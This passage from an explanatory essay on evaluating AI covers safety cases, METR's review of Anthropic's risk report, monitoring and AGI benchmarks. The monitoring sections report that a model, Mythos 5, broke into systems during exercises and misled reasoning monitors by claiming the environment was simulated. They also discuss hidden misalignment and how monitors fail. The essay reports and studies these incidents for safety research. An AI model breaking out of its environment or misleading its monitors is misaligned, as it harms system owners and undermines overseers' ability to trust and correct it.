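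Optimists therefore propose using AI systems as critics. One system writes the code, another looks for faults, and a person only has to judge the faults it reports. This is a good plan, and it makes finding faults much faster and cheaper. But the critic may stop finding faults when some remain, and repairing one fault can create another. A person might also fail to understand a real fault even after the critic points it out.

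Optimists ask for examples of faults that people can't recognise, and few people can produce one. Sceptics reply that examples would be scarce even if such faults were common, because they would go unnoticed. They are right that the lack of examples doesn't show such faults are rare, but it doesn't show they are common either. How far people can rely on AI critics probably depends on whether the critic is at least as capable as the system whose work it checks and whether the two share blind spots. Evaluators can study this by planting faults of known difficulty.

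### Reviewing a case for safety

Because no test can establish that a model is safe, Anthropic argues in several steps in its August report. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that they are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. It then argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known problems, or from hidden ones that appear only in particular contexts. Its evidence includes test results, experience with earlier models and details of how it trained the current ones.

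Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

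The review was fairly light, since it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication or made redactions, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed. If anything, the possibility of a veto would have encouraged them to be gentle, which makes their criticisms more convincing.

The distinction between limited capabilities and good safeguards matters because capabilities are growing. A system that is safe only because it can't do serious harm may become unsafe once it can. In November, METR examined the risks from models that speed up AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with access to extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed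 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Safety supports the claim that evaluation is the main difficulty left more than any earlier case does. Anthropic says that building alignment tests that represent real use is an open research problem, and METR's doubts were largely about what the company's methods could detect. But even with a perfect test, developers would learn only that something was wrong. Anthropic knew what Mythos 5 had done and could reproduce it on demand, yet it could not identify a single root cause in the model's training. A test that takes years to build and loses much of its value once developers train on it is also very different from the inexpensive, reusable grader that Wei and Foody have in mind.

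### Why developers should test anyway

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim accepts most of these criticisms but still thinks it would be foolish to give up on evaluation. People can go wrong by trusting the results too much or by ignoring them, and he points out that many who ignored them wrongly predicted that AI would never manage one task or another. Policymakers will make decisions about AI in any case, and without evaluations they would rely on impressions. Even a bad evaluation gives some information, especially to people who understand what it measured.

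How much evidence a test provides depends heavily on the result. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a crude test catches half of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It flags 140 models, of which 50 are dangerous, so a flag raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 36%. Of the 860 models that pass, 50 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the probability only to about 6%. A developer should run this test, because a flag is worth investigating. But if the developer treats a pass as permission to remove other safeguards, the test could do more harm than good.

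Manheim says useful results require full information about what the evaluators did, some context for what the score means, and a plan for acting on it. The plan is most relevant to safety, because a result that changes nobody's decision is useless, however accurate. Other researchers have similar doubts about many safety tests, because a test that only checks whether a model has reached a threshold is informative for a short time around that point, and often nobody has decided what should happen then. They expect real incidents will usually do more than test scores to make people act.

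The events of 2026 fit that expectation. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. Cotra worries that people are proposing outside auditors before anyone has settled on methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so she wants companies to publish the underlying evidence. But Manheim notes that auditors may have to keep their tests secret to stop developers from training on them, which makes the results harder for others to examine.

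### Watching models in use

Monitoring avoids some of the problems with tests because it covers what models do in actual use. A harmful act that occurs once in a million uses would probably not appear in 1,000 trials, but a service with a million uses a day would produce about one such act a day, which a monitor could catch.

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the earlier break-ins. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The cybersecurity filters in Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents the company had studied in depth, and the filters it uses when Claude works autonomously on code would have stopped two. But the monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's break-in, because they relied on its statement that the environment was simulated.

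That failure matters for any plan with several layers of protection. If a test and a monitor each miss 10% of dangerous acts, only 1% will get past both when their misses are independent, but nearly 10% will when whatever misleads one also misleads the other. A monitor that looks only at a model's actions can't be misled by the model's explanations, but it has less information about why the model acted.

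Records of past incidents also show evaluators which situations they forgot to test. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes the wider response to the incidents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

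These records leave out any incident that the search behind them misses. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of exercises that also had internet access. The company noticed those exercises in August while preparing transcripts for METR, which is now investigating independently. Learning from incidents also requires that the world can recover from them. Anthropic's risk report treats irreversible threats separately, and a monitor that raises the alarm afterwards is of little use against those.

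Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations, which might reveal whether its statements match what it internally represents as true. In the Mythos 5 case, this evidence weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. That helped Anthropic revise its first account, but evidence this weak is not a reliable test for lying. Researchers can test these methods on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, because they know which faults the methods should find. But as with the planted loopholes in coding tasks, a method that finds deliberate faults may still miss one that arose by accident.

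## General competence: whether tests can cover the range of human abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. People now use it so loosely that they can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. An agreed test would settle such disagreements. Each of the earlier cases dealt with one kind of work, such as proving theorems or running a shop, but a test of general competence would have to cover every kind or find some way to make that unnecessary.

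Some researchers list human abilities and test AI systems on each one. Others test how well a system learns something it has never seen. A third approach combines scores from many existing benchmarks into one number.

### Ten abilities borrowed from intelligence testing

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out how to test human minds. They gave people large and varied sets of tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges the results in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

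*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies it to machines. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its AGI score gives up to ten points for each of ten broad abilities. The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
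|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
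| Long-term memory storage | Describe the conflict in a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read a passage quickly and answer a question | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

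Each broad ability is divided into narrower ones. In on-the-spot reasoning, deduction is worth two points, induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth four, theory of mind (working out what other people know) is worth two, and planning and adaptation (discovering an unstated rule from feedback) are worth one each. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples rather than a fixed set of questions. Evaluators use the best tests available and judge for themselves whether a system can do each task. This makes it harder for companies to train on the test, but two careful evaluators may arrive at different total scores.

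GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. People work around this by giving a model large amounts of text at once, such as all the code of a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think this one fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

These scores are more than a year old, and some of the gaps have narrowed. GPT-5 got no points for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate on its test had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. This rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, so 51% is still high. OpenAI has also given Astra a way to keep notes during long coding sessions and to search earlier parts of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues might call this another contortion, but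 many well-educated adults also rely on notes.

### A different list of ten

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, also list ten abilities. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it
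- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Burnell and colleagues' list differs a lot from the one in *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues. *A Definition of AGI* gives speed a tenth of the points, while Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware, though they want evaluators to measure it everywhere. They count social cognition as one ability in ten. Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several other abilities, so theory of mind is worth only two points in a hundred. Both teams started from research on human psychology and still disagree this much, so there is no agreed range of abilities for a test to cover.

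Burnell and colleagues also propose a different way to score systems, based on the percentage of people a system beats on each ability. Evaluators first run the system on many tasks for each ability, using questions that have never been public and that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three imaginary systems and don't score any real ones.

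Profiles of ten abilities make it clearer what "human-level" might mean. A system that beats the median person on all ten is not equivalent to an average person, because probably only a small minority of people could do the same. If the abilities were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are related, so the real share is higher. A system at the 99th percentile on every ability would be more versatile than almost anyone alive.

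Both teams also have to decide how to handle tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this can spoil a test. If a system looks up the date of a battle on the internet, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. Their partial solution is to give human test-takers the same tools.

A more basic problem is whether a test designed for people measures the same ability in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that evidence from people can't settle this. Intelligence tests work well on people partly because human abilities are correlated. Someone with an excellent vocabulary can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, so a psychologist can test a few abilities and infer a lot about the rest. GPT-5 scored perfectly in mathematics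 and zero for storing memories, a combination that hardly any healthy person has. With machines, evaluators can't safely infer much about an ability they haven't tested, so leaving an ability out of the test matters more.

### The abilities that are hardest to test

Burnell and colleagues think good benchmarks exist for problem solving, some kinds of perception and knowledge of the world. They find large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to fill such gaps.

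Learning and long-term memory are hard to test with standard benchmarks. Suppose a manager tells an assistant on Monday to put dates in a different format. To find out whether the assistant has learned this, she has to wait until Thursday, give it an unrelated task and see whether it uses the new format without a reminder. A standard benchmark can't check this because it starts every task with no memory of earlier ones, as Yao complained. A test would also have to distinguish an assistant that never learned the format from one that learned it and then forgot, since Burnell and colleagues count these as failures of different abilities.

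Metacognition includes knowing how likely one is to be right. An evaluator can ask a model how confident it is, but the blogger zxsimon argues in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that a model might learn to state accurate confidence levels without using them to make decisions. Making the model bet would be a better test. Suppose a right answer earns $1, a wrong answer costs $3, and declining to answer costs nothing. If the model assigns a probability p to being right, its expected gain from answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 75%. By changing the stakes, an evaluator can infer the model's confidence from its choices, provided the model is trying to maximize its average winnings.

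zxsimon won the prize for a set of simple strategy games that test executive functions. In one, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. A Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, wrote that this was a critical mistake, and went on building. All five people who tried the games found them easy. These games are a good way to find such failures, but zxsimon says there is no reason to assume that a good score means good performance at real work.

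Social understanding is easy to test on paper. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind, but Mary doesn't respond to the model. The customers who talked Claudius into one discount after another watched what worked and tried again. Testing how a model handles such customers would require people, or models playing them, who have something to gain.

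### What an average hides

Even with a complete list of abilities and a good test for each, evaluators would have to decide how to combine the results. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so a single score of zero makes the mean zero. The table compares three imaginary systems. The last row is calculated by treating each score as the chance that the system succeeds when a task calls for that ability, and assuming these chances are independent.

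| | Nine scores of 100, one of 0 | Nine scores of 100, one of 10 | Ten scores of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 91 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 79 | 90 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Chance of success at a task that needs all ten | 0% | 10% | 35% |

The arithmetic mean suits a company with many separate tasks that each need one ability, with all ten needed equally often. A system with nine perfect scores and a zero could do 90% of the tasks, and people could do the rest. The geometric mean is better for judging all-round competence, because it doesn't let strength in one area make up for having no ability in another. A developer deciding what to improve should look at the lowest score. Someone who wants to hand over a task that needs all ten abilities should look at the last row, where even ten scores of 90 give only about a one-in-three chance of success.

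Hendrycks and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of ten scores but warn that it can mislead. In their example, a system that scores 90% overall but cannot store long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter summary that averages a range of means, from the arithmetic through the geometric to the harmonic, which penalizes low scores the most. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. In support, Fourati points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, which is closer to 24% than to its arithmetic mean. This is weak evidence, since two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be similar by chance.

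Stricter means also depend heavily on how evaluators measure very low scores. Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% because the calculation replaces its zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. The true geometric mean is zero, and replacing the zero with 1% would give about 39%. If a generous evaluator had given GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from zero to about 49%. A measure this sensitive to one evaluator's decision is a poor way to track progress, and publishing the ten scores avoids the problem.

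### Games without instructions

A list of abilities would matter much less if evaluators could measure how well a system acquires new ones. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two versions of ARC-AGI used coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver had to work out a rule from a few examples.

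ARC-AGI-3 uses simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, find out how the game works, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and that people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who finished it. Systems are judged on whether they finish and how many actions they need.

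Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game.

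| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps from earlier moves | Notes it chose to write | Its hidden reasoning, with summaries when the record gets long |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Worst score at any reasoning setting | 17.5% | 96.7% |
| Cost of the best run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

The difference is mostly about memory. Under the standard harness, Astra is roughly like a person playing an unfamiliar game who forgets all their thoughts after each move, except for what they wrote on a notepad, and has to keep working out again why they rejected some plan. With the adapter, Astra keeps its reasoning. It used about half as many tokens on games that it solved under both conditions, and with the adapter, how much it reasoned before each move hardly affected the score.

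OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning and dropped the oldest part of the record when it became too long. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available, so losing it was an unfamiliar handicap. Other models may benefit from a better harness too. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard, though the two figures may not cover the same games.

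ARC Prize publishes both of Astra's scores because they serve different purposes. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it is better for comparing models. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The adapter is a better guide to what customers will get. It arguably also allows a fairer comparison with people, who had no notepad during the tests but could remember what they had been thinking.

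With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines, so this is strong evidence that current AI can learn some new things quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It said from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove this, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world is much messier. Learning a job over a year is also different from learning a game in an afternoon, and assessing it would require the missing tests of long-term memory.

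### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from benchmarks that already exist. Epoch AI looks for ones that are varied, widely used, economically valuable and not yet saturated, and estimates three things from all the scores together: how capable each model is (C), how difficult each benchmark is (D), and how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability (a). In the usual form of this kind of statistical model, the expected score is

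1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its capability index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark today, and a, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability, is 0.1. At that rate of progress, the top score will be about 80% after one year, 94% after two and 98.5% after three. The benchmark is then saturated, even though models are improving as fast as before. The index can keep tracking progress because harder benchmarks replace saturated ones, and models tested on both place them on the same scale.

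o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored about 137 in September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly the same score, so recent progress has been faster than the earlier trend.

A single number works fairly well because models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at others, but it hides some differences. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index from benchmarks in one field at a time. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models have usually been better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general score suggests. By Opus 4.7, however, the gap in mathematics was less than one point. A highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being excellent in its field.

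The index is the best of the three approaches for tracking progress, but it can't show when a system has reached general competence. It compares models with one another, so no point on the scale marks the level of a well-educated adult. It also reflects only the abilities its benchmarks measure. A model could gain 14 points in a year without getting better at remembering what it learned a week earlier, if none of the benchmarks tested that.

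### Whether a sufficient test can exist

On Epoch AI's podcast, Anson Ho asked two colleagues who build benchmarks whether there could be an "AGI bench", a test so good that any system trained to saturate it would certainly be AGI. Greg Burnham thought that, in spirit, somebody could build one by combining a huge number of benchmarks, though it would be very expensive. Tom Adamczewski didn't find the idea of AGI very useful. AI systems are much better at some things than others, and he expects they could transform the economy before they can do everything people can. He would rather build benchmarks for the abilities that matter most.

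Burnham calls generalisation the "magic ingredient", meaning that success at one task is strong evidence of success at a different one, as it often is with people. He had heard the idea of testing whether an AI system could play the latest popular video game well. Adamczewski worried that generalisation may be many different things. A system that picks up new games quickly might generalise only within games, and an employer might learn little from its scores about how it would handle low-level administrative work.

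Burnham answered that evaluators could keep two very different benchmarks secret, such as boring temporary office work and video games, and see whether models improve on both at the same time. Improvement on both might be a sign of general ability. But he pointed out that an AI company might happen to buy a training environment that resembles one of the secret benchmarks, and nobody outside the company would know.

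Adamczewski has also seen AI systems repeatedly do well on benchmarks but have less effect than expected. For example, GPQA is a benchmark of graduate-level science questions that people can't answer just by searching the web. In 2020, he would have predicted that an AI able to answer such questions would have a much larger effect on the economy than such systems had. Burnham thinks people expected too much of these benchmarks, but that the results were still a sign of something important, given how much money has since gone into AI.

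Burnham and Ho agree that benchmarks are worth building even if none is sufficient. Burnham says a benchmark is useful even if it is saturated on the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. GPQA took about two years to saturate, but Ho says most benchmarks now last only months.

In a May 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Burnham argued that the old recipe for reasoning benchmarks no longer worked. The recipe called for text-only tasks that took an expert a few hours at most, were easy to grade, and on which experts still beat AI. He proposed dropping at least one of these requirements.

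- Add pictures. Epoch staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%.
- Make the tasks longer. A model could play a long series of games of *Magic: The Gathering*, since that is how people get good at it. This would also test learning from experience.
- Accept work that is hard to grade, such as turning a set of data into an article worth publishing.
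- Set tasks beyond any human expert, such as unsolved mathematics problems, or making a widely used program run as fast as possible.

These are good ideas, and the last one could keep benchmarks useful for a long time, because there is often no obvious limit to how well a system can do. But they are ways to find tasks that current models can't do, and a test of general competence also has to include everything else. Harder tasks also take more time and money to create.

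The AI researcher Lun Wang warned in May 2026 that tests built for present models miss new kinds of ability. GPT-6 Astra may have shown a small example of one. While playing ARC-AGI-3, it invented a compact shorthand for the rules of each game, the positions of objects and its own plans. The benchmark scores only actions, so this ability doesn't appear in the model's 99.9% score, and ARC Prize learned of it by reading the model's notes. Burnell and colleagues are also certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit their list. Some systems can already perceive the world through lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and no test of human abilities covers that.

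Tests of human abilities miss anything a system can do that people can't. This doesn't matter if evaluators only want to know whether the system has matched human abilities. But if they want to know what it might do, helpful or harmful, even a complete set of these tests might give them false confidence.

### From separate abilities to a job

Even if evaluators agreed on ten abilities and a system got full marks for each, it might still be unable to do a job, because most jobs combine several abilities in an order that nobody specifies. When a customer calls to complain, an office manager has to follow the complaint, remember what a colleague promised the customer last month, notice that she isn't sure whether the promise still holds, and decide whether to check before answering. A system could pass a separate test of each ability and still fail to connect the complaint with the promise.

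Hendrycks and colleagues note that complex tasks rarely use one ability alone, and some of their tests combine several, such as answering questions about a film. Burnell and colleagues included problem solving and social cognition for the same reason. But ten abilities form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group can be used in many kinds of work, so any set of tests could cover only a small sample of these uses.

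A failure to combine abilities could instead be a weakness in a single ability that the tests measured badly. For example, the shop-managing agent Luna forgot its own attendance policy. It lacked what Burnell and colleagues call prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something when the moment comes. Better tests of separate abilities might therefore have predicted this failure. But if evaluators add an entry to their list of abilities after every failure, they can't tell when the list is complete.

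There is also direct evidence that high scores on general tests don't guarantee competence at a job. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline at learning new games and held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index until November, but neither it nor its successor met the Epoch Automation Reports' standard for an employee.

Low scores are more informative than high ones. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten abilities can't match the generality of human intelligence, however well it does on the others. A low score also helps explain the system's failures at work and gives developers something to fix. Burnell and colleagues say that testing abilities is no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do, and that researchers still have to show how each ability relates to performance in practice.

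As zxsimon notes, employers hiring people can draw on decades of research linking ability test results to success at work, but hardly any such research exists for language models. To produce it, researchers would have to measure the abilities of many AI systems and track how each one performed in real jobs. By the time they had results, companies would probably be using newer models with different strengths and weaknesses, and the researchers would need to check whether the same links still held.
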